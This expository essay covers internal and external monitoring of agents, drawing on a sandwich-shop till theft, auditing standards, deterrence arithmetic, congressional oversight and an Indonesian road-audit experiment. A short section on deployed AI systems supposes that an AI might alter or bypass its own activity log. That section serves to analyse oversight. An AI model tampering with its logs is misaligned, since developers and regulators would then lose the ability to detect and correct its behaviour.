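# Internal and external monitoring of delegated agents, from public officials to deployed AI systems

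## What internal and external monitoring are

Delegation means that one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent. Voters are principals when they elect an official, as are shareholders when their company employs a manager, or a business when it uses an AI system to answer its customers. Monitoring means checking what the agent does, and the monitor can be a person, an institution or a program. In internal monitoring, the principal or its staff read records and reports that come from inside the chain of delegation. External monitoring is checking by parties outside that chain, such as courts, the press, watchdog groups and people whom the work affects.

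People delegate what they lack the skill or time to do themselves, and they lose some control by doing so. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* models this tradeoff, in which an agent with more real authority shows more initiative and the principal keeps less control. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the work behind that year's economics prize, says the problem arises when the parties' interests conflict and the principal cannot perfectly observe what the agent does. If either condition is absent, the problem mostly disappears, because an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants needs no watching, and a principal who sees every act can reward or punish each one. When both conditions hold, economists speak of hidden action.

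A principal can often uncover hidden information if it bears the cost. Harris and Raviv (1979) credit an earlier model by Townsend with treating information this way, as something one party can get from another at a cost. This cost keeps checking incomplete, and the economist George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, thought it the decisive reason no society enforces a rule completely. He gives figures for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labels on furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, for $1,272,000 plus overhead. That comes to about $100 a plant, or nearly $6,000 a settled case. Nobody could tell from these totals how much mislabelling the inspectors had missed.

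### A till in Missouri

Krebs on Security (2022), a news site on computer crime, describes an everyday case. Steve Saladin owned a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Sunset Hills, Missouri, and employed a married couple to manage it. By his account, one of them would take an order at the drive-through. If the customer paid cash, the other would make change and then delete the order before the system completed it and printed a receipt. He estimated the loss at close to $100,000. This is an employer's allegation, made while his lawyers and the police were still working on the case.

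Cash registers exist to stop this kind of theft. James Ritty, an Ohio saloon keeper, patented the first one on 4 November 1879 to keep his staff from pocketing customers' money, and later owners of the business added a paper roll for further security, according to the Library of Congress' *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2010). A register lets the owner check that recorded sales equal the cash in the drawer. The scheme that Saladin described evades this check because the order never reaches the sales log and the money never stays in the drawer, so the two totals still match.

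Saladin took over the Monday and Tuesday shifts so that the couple could have two days off together, and over several weeks he noticed that cash takings were substantially larger on those nights than on the others. He then sent friends through the drive-through to see whether they would get receipts when they paid cash. Afterwards he fired the couple, closed the shop, and decided that all his stores would carry a sign offering $10 to any customer who reports not getting a receipt. Such signs are common. According to Econlib (2013), an economics site, they get customers to monitor the clerks directly, at the cost to the company of an occasional free purchase.

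### Who made the evidence, and to whom does the monitor answer?

These two questions classify most checks, including those in the sandwich shop. A check of the sales log is internal on both counts because the managers created the log by entering the sales, and the owner read it. A customer who drives off without a receipt is external on both counts because she saw the sale herself and has no obligation to the owner.

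The origin of evidence matters because whoever makes a record can leave things out of it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, covers this in its standard *AS 1105*. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally considered more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly counts for more than evidence she gets second-hand. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself. The auditor may use the company's own figures, but she must test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so.

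What happens to a monitor's finding depends on whom the monitor answers to. Jeremy Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, distinguishes two kinds of accountability. In agent-accountability, an agent owes his principal an account of what he has done in her name, as an estate agent does to a client. She may demand it for any reason, choose the standard for judging it, and dismiss him. In forensic-accountability, a court or similar body judges a person's conduct against an existing standard, and the person answers to the law more than to anybody in particular. Internal monitoring serves agent-accountability. The finding goes to the principal, who can act on it, forgive the agent or keep it secret. External monitors more often appeal to a standard that the principal did not write and cannot waive.

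Waldron insists that an agent must give his principal the information in a form she can understand, and may not tell her to find it out for herself. That seems right as a statement of duty, but it has an obvious weakness as a method of verification, because an agent with something to hide writes the account himself.

Some monitors are internal on one of the two questions and external on the other. Saladin's friends gathered their own evidence at the window but reported to him. Conversely, an outside auditor with inside access does not belong to the organisation she checks, but its staff wrote most of what she reads. How external she is depends on who chose her, who pays her, which files she may open and whether she may publish. The PCAOB's standard addresses a related problem by requiring auditors to judge how far any restrictions or disclaimers attached to third-party evidence reduce its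 reliability.

Whether a hired outsider makes a better monitor than an employee depends on what each has at stake. Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, examined this for a firm that may or may not need restructuring. The principal cannot see whether the monitor makes an effort. A monitor who does gets the right answer more often than not, while one who doesn't does no better than chance. An employee who would gain from restructuring when the firm needs it wants an accurate answer, so he is the better choice. An employee who would lose by it, for example because the firm is overstaffed, prefers a muddled answer, so the principal does better with a consultant who has no stake. Will concludes that insiders are suited to detecting problems that arise outside the firm, such as a shift in demand, and outsiders to detecting problems that arise within it, which would include misconduct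 by the firm's own people.

The result holds only if monitors cannot forge their findings. If they can, the principal can keep the consultant honest only by paying him the same fee whatever he reports, which gives him no reason to look hard. In that case, she employs an insider or nobody. Will's consultant, like the employee, works for the principal, so the model applies much more to hired auditors than to courts or newspapers.

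When a principal does all the checking herself and only she sees what she found, the agent has reason to fear that she will invent a fault to cut his pay. Khalil, Lawarree and Scott (2013), in *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information*, compare this with the risk that a third-party monitor may take a bribe from the agent to hide a finding, which economists call collusion. In their model, the two problems do equal damage when the information arrives after the work is finished. When it arrives earlier, the principal's own monitoring is better unless collusion is hard to arrange, because she can then scale back the task, not just impose a fine.

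### From record to sanction

Internal monitoring begins with a record of the act as it happens, made in a till, a ledger or a time sheet. The equivalent for an AI system is a log, a stored, time-stamped record of what the system received, produced and did. The agent or a supervisor then condenses the records into a report that the principal can read. Next, someone reconciles the report by comparing it with another figure that should agree with it. The standard example is comparing cash with recorded sales. Saladin's comparison of his own nights with the couple's was a looser version. Auditors would call it an analytical procedure, which tests whether figures are plausible in relation to each other. Finally, the monitor inspects the goods, the original documents or the staff at work, and may repeat a procedure herself to see whether she gets the same result.

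The PCAOB's standard describes the limits of inspection. Watching people work provides evidence only about the time they were observed, and they may work differently because someone is watching. An auditor may select the largest or most suspicious items, which is often sensible, but she cannot project the results to the remaining items.

Worse, an omission in the record carries through every later step. If an accountant had drawn a hundred orders from Saladin's sales log and checked each one, she would have found nothing wrong, because the stolen orders were no longer in the log. To find a missing entry, she would have to start from something outside the log, such as a customer or a count of bread rolls, and look for the matching entry. Auditors therefore distinguish tests for overstatement from tests for understatement, and a test designed for one can be useless for the other.

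External monitoring tends to start with somebody who is hurt, puzzled or disloyal. A customer complains, or an employee leaks a document. At that stage it is only a lead. To make a finding of it, the monitor needs evidence that the agent did not produce and could not edit, such as a bank's statement, a witness or a fresh measurement. Then come tests that the agent does not control, either in public, where others can repeat them, or against an opponent, as when a lawyer cross-examines. Saladin's test purchases were a small private instance. The end of the process is a sanction, and here external monitors usually depend on somebody else. A reporter cannot fire anyone. A court, a regulator, the voters or the principal has to act on what she found. (Writers on the United States Congress call it a fire alarm when a principal waits for outsiders to complain, and a police patrol when it samples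 the agent's activity itself.)

In Missouri the principal fired the managers and also turned to outside parties, namely lawyers and the police. He also had the option of reporting the managers to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. According to Krebs on Security, an IRS criminal investigator told an audience that the agency must look into every notice it receives from an employer about unreported income. Wilful tax evasion can bring up to five years in prison.

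External monitors see little of what happens inside, and they may have no reason to report what they do see. The drive-through customers paid the right price and got their sandwiches. A missing receipt could have meant theft or an empty paper roll, but the customers lost nothing either way. The $10 offered on the sign gives them a reason to report a missing receipt even when they have no complaint.

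### The same log, one level up

Saladin was his managers' principal, but he also owes his franchisor, Jimmy John's, a fee on his sales, and he had to work out how to pay it on the stolen ones. He can use the sales log as internal monitoring of his staff, but any total he passes on from it is, to Jimmy John's, a franchisee's report about himself.

AI systems in use belong to the same kind of chain. The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use; sometimes one company is both. When a developer keeps logs of what its AI system does and has its staff read them, it is monitoring the system internally, and it may do so very well. The public sees none of this unless the developer reports it, and even then the developer is reporting on itself. Engineers who control a log can use it to settle a question, but it is much weaker evidence for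 a regulator who has to take their word that it is complete.

Banks and investment funds often monitor company managers on behalf of investors. Gryglewicz and Mayer call this delegated monitoring a "double agency problem" because the monitor is also an agent, with temptations of its own. An AI developer is in much the same position. It may want to catch its AI system misbehaving but prefer that outsiders not find out. The AI system might alter or bypass the log, and the developer might withhold all or part of it, so a safeguard against tampering by one does not prevent tampering by the other.

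The parallel is imperfect because the public never hired the developer and cannot dismiss it, so Waldron's agent-accountability fits only loosely. Much of what a developer owes outsiders comes from laws and contracts, and his forensic accountability fits those duties better.

### When checking deters

Monitoring also deters people it never catches, if they expect that it might catch them. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of discovery and the size of the punishment as things that public policy can set. Stigler's first approximation was that deterrence equals the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain loss of $100. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, the essentials of this idea were already in Bentham in 1789.

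Write *p* for the probability that a monitor detects the misconduct and punishment follows, *F* for the penalty and *G* for the agent's gain. Misconduct stops paying when

*p* × *F* > *G*

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, *p* has to exceed 10/40, or 25%. This assumes the agent keeps the gain even if he is caught. If he also had to return the gain, the threshold would drop to 10/50, or 20%. The condition also assumes that the agent weighs penalties, as a manager or a company does. It is much less clear that an AI agent does, and detecting its misbehavior is useful mainly because the developer can then stop or correct the system.

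Now suppose an internal check catches 20% of misconduct. The expected penalty is 8, less than the gain of 10, so the agent goes ahead. An external monitor who catches 10% would deter even less alone. But if the two work independently, the chance that an act escapes both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so together they catch 28%. (Adding 20 and 10 would double-count the 2% of acts that both catch.) The expected penalty rises to 11.2, and the agent no longer gains from misconduct. If the external monitor sees only what the internal records already reveal, it catches only acts that the internal check has also caught, and the total stays at 20%.

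| Who is checking | Share caught | Expected penalty | Gain of 10 deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal check alone | 20% | 8 | No |
| External monitor alone | 10% | 4 | No |
| Both, independent of each other | 28% | 11.2 | Yes |
| Both, external monitor sees only what internal records reveal | 20% | 8 | No |

Most real monitors fall somewhere between full independence and full overlap. The internal check misses 80 of every hundred acts, so the external monitor has to catch more than five of those 80, about one in sixteen, to raise the total caught above 25%. Catching any of the other 20 doesn't add to the total. The same logic underlies the informativeness principle, published separately by Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell in 1979, which says that a contract should tie pay to every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. A second reading of the same sales log adds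 no such information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates the principle with the share price of a manager's firm, which is a better guide to her work when her employer compares it with the prices of similar firms.

Will notes that a second monitor who sees exactly the same signals can still help by getting the other to report truthfully. If an internal auditor conceals half of what he finds, the 20% becomes 10% in practice, and an outsider with the same view might bring it back to 20% but cannot raise it further.

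Repetition raises the agent's risk by the same arithmetic. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each deleted order at the drive-through had carried a 1% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in a hundred deletions would have been 63%. Stigler concluded that a criminal has a strong incentive to act seldom and for large sums.

Adding a monitor can also change the detection rates of the existing ones. Gailmard, in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled several legislative principals who oversee one bureaucracy and learn whatever any one of them finds out. For some levels of cost, they check less than would serve their joint interest. Something similar could happen between an owner and his customers. If Saladin relied on the $10 sign and cut his own checks from 20% to 15%, he and his customers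 would together catch 23.5%, and theft would be profitable again.

A principal who cannot afford more detection could raise the penalty instead. In theory, this costs little, and a penalty of 51 would let the 20% check deter misconduct on its own. Stigler had two objections. First, very heavy penalties for small offences remove the reason to stop at small ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Second, monitors make mistakes, and punishing innocent people weakens the incentive to stay innocent. Suppose an honest agent has a 5% risk of receiving the penalty of 40. Misconduct then raises his risk by 23 points, from 5% to 28%, and his expected penalty by 9.2. This is less than his gain of 10, so the two independent monitors no longer deter him.

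## How the United States Congress checks its agencies

Congress writes statutes but leaves much of their content to executive agencies. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-insurance law, is more than 2,400 pages long but does not specify whether insured women must pay part of the cost of contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services decided that by issuing a rule, as Magazinnik notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Congress is the principal and the department is its agent, and the department usually knows much more than Congress about what a rule will do.

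Many political scientists used to think that Congress supervised its agencies poorly. In 1968 John Bibby called oversight Congress's "neglected function". Committees seldom reviewed an agency's work systematically, and critics inferred that the agencies were running themselves. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that the critics were looking for only one kind of oversight.

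### Patrols and alarms

In a police patrol, which is a form of internal monitoring, Congress itself looks for problems at an agency. Members and their staff read the agency's documents, commission scientific studies, observe its work in the field and hold hearings. A fire alarm relies on external monitors. Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency, and it acts when one of them complains.

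McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want to be re-elected, and so look for credit and avoid blame. A legislator on patrol spends much of her time on decisions that no voter objects to. If she waits for alarms, she works only on matters that some constituent cares about, and the complainant has already done the work of finding the problem. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina for a similar point, that routine oversight takes time and effort and brings little political reward, while responding to an alarm makes headlines. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators will prefer alarms, and that a Congress that rarely patrols may still control its agencies well.

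### What an alarm needs

Checking an agency requires someone who knows what it is doing, has a place to object and can afford to object. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, review the statutes Congress has used to meet these requirements. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce that it intends to make a rule, invite comments from interested parties, and open its draft to public criticism. People who stand to lose from the rule therefore learn of it before it binds them, and the agency leaves a written record.

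Objectors may also go to court if they have standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. The test is normally demanding. Lupia and McCubbins give the example of black parents who objected when the Internal Revenue Service recognised the tax-exempt status of racially discriminatory private schools. Federal courts would not hear them unless their own children had suffered unequal treatment. But Congress can relax the test. The 1946 Act opens the courts to anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action, and environmental statutes such as the Endangered Species Act of 1973 allow challenges based on the interests of threatened wildlife.

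Even with standing to sue, a million consumers who each lose a dollar are unlikely to hire a lawyer. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore included help with collective action as part of an alarm system. Some federal agencies have set up offices of consumers' counsel, which give such litigants money to challenge the agencies' own proposals.

### The 1997 air-quality rule

*What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) follows one agency decision through Congress. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. Medical experts testified that the limits would improve health in polluted areas, especially for the elderly and for children with asthma. The limits would also impose large costs on steelmakers, mines, utilities and other polluting industries.

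Industry groups sounded the alarm in Congress about the EPA's proposal. They predicted job losses and brought in toxicologists and epidemiologists to dispute the evidence linking particles of a given size to worse health. The EPA could not have hidden the proposal from them because the law required it to publish one. The groups were fighting the policy, not accusing the agency of secretly breaking the law, and they stood to save a great deal of money if they won.

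Most of the lobbying targeted the 51-member House Commerce Committee. About a quarter of its members wrote to the EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, and their letters went into the public docket of comments on the rule. Two subcommittees jointly held five hearings. Hall and Miler counted every substantive comment that members made in the letters and hearings, and found that individual members made up to 40 comments against the proposal and up to 22 for it. They also interviewed 15 of the leading lobbyists and asked how often they had contacted each member's office.

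Industry lobbyists contacted their allies in Congress over three times as often as they contacted uncommitted members, and almost six times as often as opponents. They gave these allies data and questions to ask at hearings. One lobbyist recalled "panic calls" from congressional staff who needed questions at the last minute. Hall and Miler see this help as a subsidy, because the group that raises the alarm also does part of the overseer's work.

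The subsidy increased the number of comments members made on the rule. Hall and Miler estimate that a member friendly to industry made about 2.5 comments against the rule if no industry lobbyist contacted her, about four after 30 contacts, and about 12.5 after 80. Thirty contacts with health and environmental lobbyists raised a sympathetic member's comments from about one to almost four. These contacts worked at least as well as industry's, but industry had about twice as many. Campaign contributions made no detectable difference once Hall and Miler accounted for lobbying.

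President Clinton approved the EPA's new standards in June 1997, even though the alarm had brought a vigorous response from Congress. Hall and Miler observe that an agency keeps more discretion when legislators send it conflicting signals, as they did here. They don't claim that this unusually prominent case is typical, but it shows that a complaint can get Congress to respond without getting the agency to change course. An alarm also proves little, since industry would have complained about an expensive rule whether or not the science supported it.

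### When can a legislator believe an informant?

Lupia and McCubbins addressed this problem of credibility. A legislator can find out what an agency is doing by looking for herself, by asking the agency or by asking a knowledgeable third party. Looking for herself takes up the time she meant to save by delegating. The agency may prefer not to tell her, and the third party has interests of its own. They reason that anyone who sends a message has an opportunity to lie, so she needs to know whether the sender also has a motive.

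In their model, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player wants the outcome to be as close as possible to his or her own ideal point. An agency has proposed a new policy. The legislator can accept it or keep the status quo, but she can't see where on the line the proposal lies. An informant who can see it tells her that it is better for her than the status quo, or that it is worse. With probability *v* a verifier then reveals the truth, and an informant who lied pays a penalty *t*. On average, then, a lie costs

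*t* × *v*

The legislator may also pay to look for herself, which is the model's version of a police patrol.

Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that help a legislator learn from an informant: a penalty for lying, some chance of verification, an informant who shares her goals, and effort or expense by someone who knows the facts. Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are absent, she learns nothing, and if she also lacks the resources to investigate for herself, delegating the decision amounts to giving up control of it.

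Similar preferences help because someone who wants much the same things as a legislator has little to gain by misleading her. An agency's effort helps less directly. An agency wouldn't spend staff time on a proposal that changed almost nothing, so when it proposes something, she can infer that the change is probably substantial, but not whether she will like it. Congress can deliberately increase the work required. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for instance, the EPA must design a testing rule for a chemical before it can write a rule to regulate it. But if Congress requires too much work, the agency does nothing, and Congress might as well not have delegated the matter.

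Penalties and verification together let her draw a specific inference. Suppose the informant's average penalty for a lie is 0.1. He won't lie to move the outcome by 0.1 or less, so when he says "better", she can rule out proposals that are worse than the status quo and within 0.1 of it. She cannot rule out proposals that are much worse, because lying about those may be worth a modest penalty. This seems to me the most important limit on the result.

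A numerical example from their appendix illustrates the conditions. Let the legislator's ideal point be 0.5, the status quo 0.2 and the agency's ideal point 0.1. At first, the agency can make proposals for free and there is no informant. The legislator thinks the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. She therefore expects it to be 0.25 from her ideal point on average, closer than the status quo, which is 0.3 away, so she accepts. But the agency has proposed 0.1, and she ends up 0.4 away.

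Now let each proposal cost the agency 0.05. She can infer that the proposal isn't between 0.15 and 0.25, but this barely changes the average and she accepts again. (If the cost were 0.1 or more, the agency would make no proposal, because moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1 gains it only 0.1.)

In the next case, the informant can lie without penalty. His ideal point is 0.1, the same as the agency's, but the legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that it is 0.5, the same as hers. By Lupia and McCubbins's calculation, her beliefs imply about an 84% chance that he ranks the proposal and the status quo as she does. He tells her that the proposal is better. She believes him, which is reasonable given what she knows, and the resulting policy is again 0.4 from her ideal point.

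Finally, suppose a lie carries an average penalty of 0.1 for him. That cancels the 0.1 he would gain, so he no longer benefits from lying. He tells her that the proposal is worse, and she rejects it.

| What changes | Legislator's decision | Outcome | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free proposals, no informant | Accepts | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A proposal costs the agency 0.05 | Accepts | 0.1 | 0.4 |
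| An informant joins who can lie for free | Accepts after a false "better" | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A lie costs him 0.1 on average | Rejects after a true "worse" | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Because the informant is honest, the legislator avoids a policy change that would leave her worse off. She still doesn't get the policy she wants, because she can only accept or reject what the agency offers.

Thousands of groups compete for legislators' time, and Lupia and McCubbins argue that a lobbyist who misleads a member of Congress may not get another meeting. Rival groups help members check what they are told, because each would like to expose the other's errors. Congress also has its own investigator, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). Congress created the office in 1921 to audit agencies' books, and it also investigates their performance at members' request.

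The fight over the air rule had some of these features, since two hostile coalitions disputed the science in public. But Hall and Miler found no sign that lobbying influenced undecided legislators. Lobbyists talked to legislators who shared their views. This fits the condition about similar preferences, but it gives little reason to think that alarms inform Congress as a whole.

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubted that similar preferences would help much with regulation. The informants are the winners and losers, such as polluters and the people who suffer from pollution. Congress and the agency answer to both sides, so their positions will almost always lie in between. Legislators know roughly what the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and the National Coal Association want from air-quality policy, but they are less sure what the current policy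 is achieving. If Bawn is right, and I think she is about cases like the EPA's, then Congress has to rely mostly on penalties and verification.

### Silence and false alarms

Bawn's comment also points to a general difficulty with fire alarms. An organised group has the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to lose if it lies about it. Unorganised people must first spend money to find out what the agency is proposing, and they have no reputation at stake. The people with the most to lose may therefore say nothing, or say something Congress has little reason to trust.

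Some errors have no victim who would want to complain. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes a model by Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients object when it refuses them a benefit but never when it grants one, deserved or not. Students treat grades from teaching assistants the same way. Saladin's cash customers also had little reason to complain, since they lost nothing by not getting a receipt. An official who wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to grant benefits too often. The same bias can affect any law that relies on complaints, including New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

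There can also be too many alarms. Cameron and Gordon cite work by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on American appeals courts, where a judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court that her colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If her views are extreme, she will dissent over departures the Court would rather let pass. Eventually the Court may stop paying attention and miss the serious departures too.

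Terry Moe objected to the inference that alarms give Congress control. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his criticism, he argued that theories of congressional control assume it exists and then illustrate how it might work. Legislators will act on an alarm only if they have an electoral reason to, so an agency can drift far from what Congress wanted without anyone in Congress correcting it. Rachel Potter, whose work Magazinnik sets beside McCubbins and Schwartz, adds that agencies respond to procedures and can turn them to their advantage. The agency moves first, and it can use rules to bind itself in ways that suit it.

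Defenders reply that good control is hard to see. In a 1982 article available on the Cato Institute's website, Weingast and Moran argued that Congress steers agencies mainly through budgets, appointments and informal contact between staff, and saves hearings and investigations for agencies that get out of hand. On this view, a shortage of hearings may mean that agencies are doing what Congress wants. The argument is coherent but hard to test, because a Congress that had lost interest would also hold few hearings. Telling the two apart would require independent evidence of what the agencies did.

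### Leaving it to another committee

Each agency also answers to both the House and the Senate, and within each chamber to separate committees that authorise its programmes and appropriate its money. In Gailmard's model, each legislative principal learns whatever the others discover, and they may fail to check the agency even when they all want exactly the same thing from it.

Suppose each of two committees would gain 10 from knowing the true cost of an agency's project. An audit costs 6 and finds the answer half the time. One audit is worth 5 to each committee, or 10 to the two together, which is more than it costs. But neither committee will pay 6 to gain 5, so neither audits. If the committee that ran the audit also gained 2 from favourable headlines, one of them would find it worthwhile.

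If audits instead found the answer nine times in ten, a single audit would be worth 9 to each committee, and one committee would run it. A second audit would add only 0.9 to each, so neither would have reason to run it. Gailmard's model therefore produces both of the old views, with too little oversight at some parameter values and the right amount at others. In some cases, more effective auditing encourages the other principals to free-ride so much that the principals as a group end up worse off.

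McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms have this problem too. A committee has to spend time hearing a complaint and checking whether it is true, and the interest group that supplies the information may want a concession in return. Other committees can wait and read what it finds.

### What Congress does in practice

Counting hearings can't show whether Congress relies more on patrols or alarms, because McCubbins and Schwartz listed hearings among the methods of a patrol, while the five hearings on the air rule followed an alarm. The evidence does count against the old belief that Congress simply neglects oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite a series of studies in which committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. They add that committees often respond to alarms in ways that make them look good to interest groups and constituents, as McCubbins and Schwartz would expect.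 Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

Congress may be putting less effort into oversight. MacDonald (2023) examined one committee's hearings on matters other than pending bills and found that a shrinking share of its agenda concerned oversight of the bureaucracy. He leaves open whether the same is true of other committees.

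LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes Elaine Kamarck's proposal for a permanent congressional office of specialists who would collect warnings from all the existing oversight bodies each year, in time for the budget, and look for failures before anyone complained. A single office with this duty would be less likely to leave the work to others. But it would still report to legislators, who would have to find its warnings worth acting on before any voter had noticed a problem.

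## Auditors, villagers and the press as checks on public spending

We can't easily tell whether patrols or alarms work better in Congress, because nobody can see what an agency would have done under the other kind of oversight. A randomised experiment can make that comparison, and Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran one in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. In some villages he arranged for government auditors to check the project, which is close to a police patrol. In others he made it easier for residents to question the officials in charge, which is closer to a fire alarm.

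### The road projects

The money came from the Kecamatan Development Project, an Indonesian government programme that used a World Bank loan to pay for public works in about 15,000 villages a year. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its whole ordinary budget. An elected implementation team bought materials, hired labour and surfaced a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The team had two main ways to steal. It could agree with a supplier to list more rock on the receipt than was delivered, and take a kickback. It could also get neighbours to work unpaid, as Javanese villagers often do on public works, and bill the programme for their wages.

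The programme already used both kinds of check, though weakly. The team got its money in three instalments, and before the second and third it had to account for its spending at an open village meeting. Usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, most of them from the village elite. The government's development audit agency, BPKP, audited about 4% of projects.

Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100% in 283 villages and left it at 4% in the other 325. He randomized audits by subdistrict rather than by village, because officials who heard that a neighboring village would be audited might have expected an audit too. For the accountability meetings, he randomized separately by village. Residents received invitations in 199 villages, invitations with an anonymous comment form attached in 202, and neither in 207. The project teams learned their villages' assignments after their plans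 and budgets were final but before they had bought anything, so they could not respond by choosing a different project.

BPKP took steps to make the threat of audits believable. It wrote to each team, audited one village in every selected subdistrict during construction, and then wrote again to say that it would audit all the villages at the end. It carried out those final audits as promised. The auditors read their findings aloud at a special village meeting.

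Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one, so he can fill the room with his supporters. Olken's project sent out 300 or 500 invitations per meeting, enough for about half the households. Villagers put their comment forms in sealed boxes, and a member of the research staff read a summary to the meeting.

### Digging up the evidence

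Olken could not judge the treatments by the number of irregularities that auditors found or villagers reported, since more checking would raise both numbers even if theft fell. He needed a measure that came from neither the village team nor the monitors. After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village and asked workers which tasks the project had paid for. Olken used these data to estimate what each road had actually cost and compared his estimate, item by item, with the team's accounts. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers until the engineers arrived.

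Some material is lost without any theft, for instance when sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, Olken's team built four short test roads and measured the materials before and after they went in. Olken defines the gap as the logarithm of reported spending minus the logarithm of estimated spending. Suppose a village reports 100 cubic metres of sand and the engineers find 70. If normal losses are a tenth of the sand, the village probably used about 78 cubic metres, and the gap is roughly 25%. If normal losses are a fifth, the village used 87.5 and the gap is only 13%.

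Across all the villages, about 24% of spending was missing. That figure depends on an allowance based on the test roads and could be too high. The difference between two groups of villages is more reliable, because the same allowance applies to both and any error in it largely cancels out. Olken dropped about 12% of the villages, some because he could not match their accounts to the road and a few because they had laid asphalt and would not let the engineers break it. The dropped villages were spread evenly across the treatments.

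The table gives his main estimates for the roads. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect.

| Treatment and type of spending | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated change, in points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit, all major items | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 | 6% |
| Invitations, all major items | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.1 | 56% |
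| Invitations and comment forms, all major items | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.2 | 46% |
| Invitations, unskilled wages only | 36.9% | 18.0% | −18.7 | 6% |
| Invitations, materials only | 20.9% | 22.1% | +1.4 | 73% |

### What the audits achieved

Olken estimated that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or almost a third. The estimate is a little uncertain. It was higher and more certain, at 9.1 points, when he included the culverts and retaining walls that went with the roads, but one alternative calculation for the roads alone gave only 4.8.

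All of the missing money, and all of the improvement, was in the quantities of materials rather than their prices. Even without an audit, the teams reported honest prices, presumably because anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, while the amount of gravel in a road is hard to check once people are driving on it. Villages that BPKP visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit when the engineers came, so the prospect of an audit, rather than any correction the auditors ordered, seems to have changed the teams' behaviour.

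Olken calls these audits external because the auditors came from outside the village, but they were internal monitoring in other respects. The central government was the principal that had handed over the money, and the auditors worked for its own agency and reported to it. The village team had also written much of the paperwork they read. The public meeting was the external part, because people with no duty to the government heard the findings there and could act on them. Taxpayers paid for the audits, so the auditors did not depend on the village teams for a fee.

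J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary of the experiment by a research network that runs field trials on poverty, also notes that many people considered the auditors' agency itself corrupt. If the auditors had sold clean reports, more audits would only have moved money from village officials to auditors. Olken could check the auditors' reports against a second, independent measurement, known as a backcheck, because his engineers had filled in the same checklist without sharing their results. The auditors were not simply making up their reports, since their scores were positively related to the engineers' scores, and villages they scored well on administration had less money missing.

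The auditors' scores for the construction itself had no detectable relation to the missing money. Although they visited the roads, they apparently learned more about theft from the state of the files than from inspecting the construction.

### Why almost a fifth was still missing

Officials who are certain to be audited may still go unpunished. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were nearly always procedural. In half the villages the team had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, in 38% it had not followed the tendering rules, and in 17% it lacked receipts. One team had no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, but the cement may still have been used in the road. Olken found very few cases, if any, in which the auditors had enough evidence for a prosecution.

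Prosecutions of village officials were rare. An official caught stealing was more likely to have to return the money in public, and a village head could lose the next election. Where the head faced an election within two years, the estimates imply that an audit that was certain to happen reduced missing spending to about 6%. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a subgroup, but it fits the idea that audits deter more when someone can use the findings.

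Some officials may also have benefited by getting jobs for their relatives. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials eight points more likely, when only 30% of households had such work. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction but not who had the jobs. Hiring relatives can be innocent, since a team that fears an audit may want workers it trusts. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs, but he doesn't consider the question settled.

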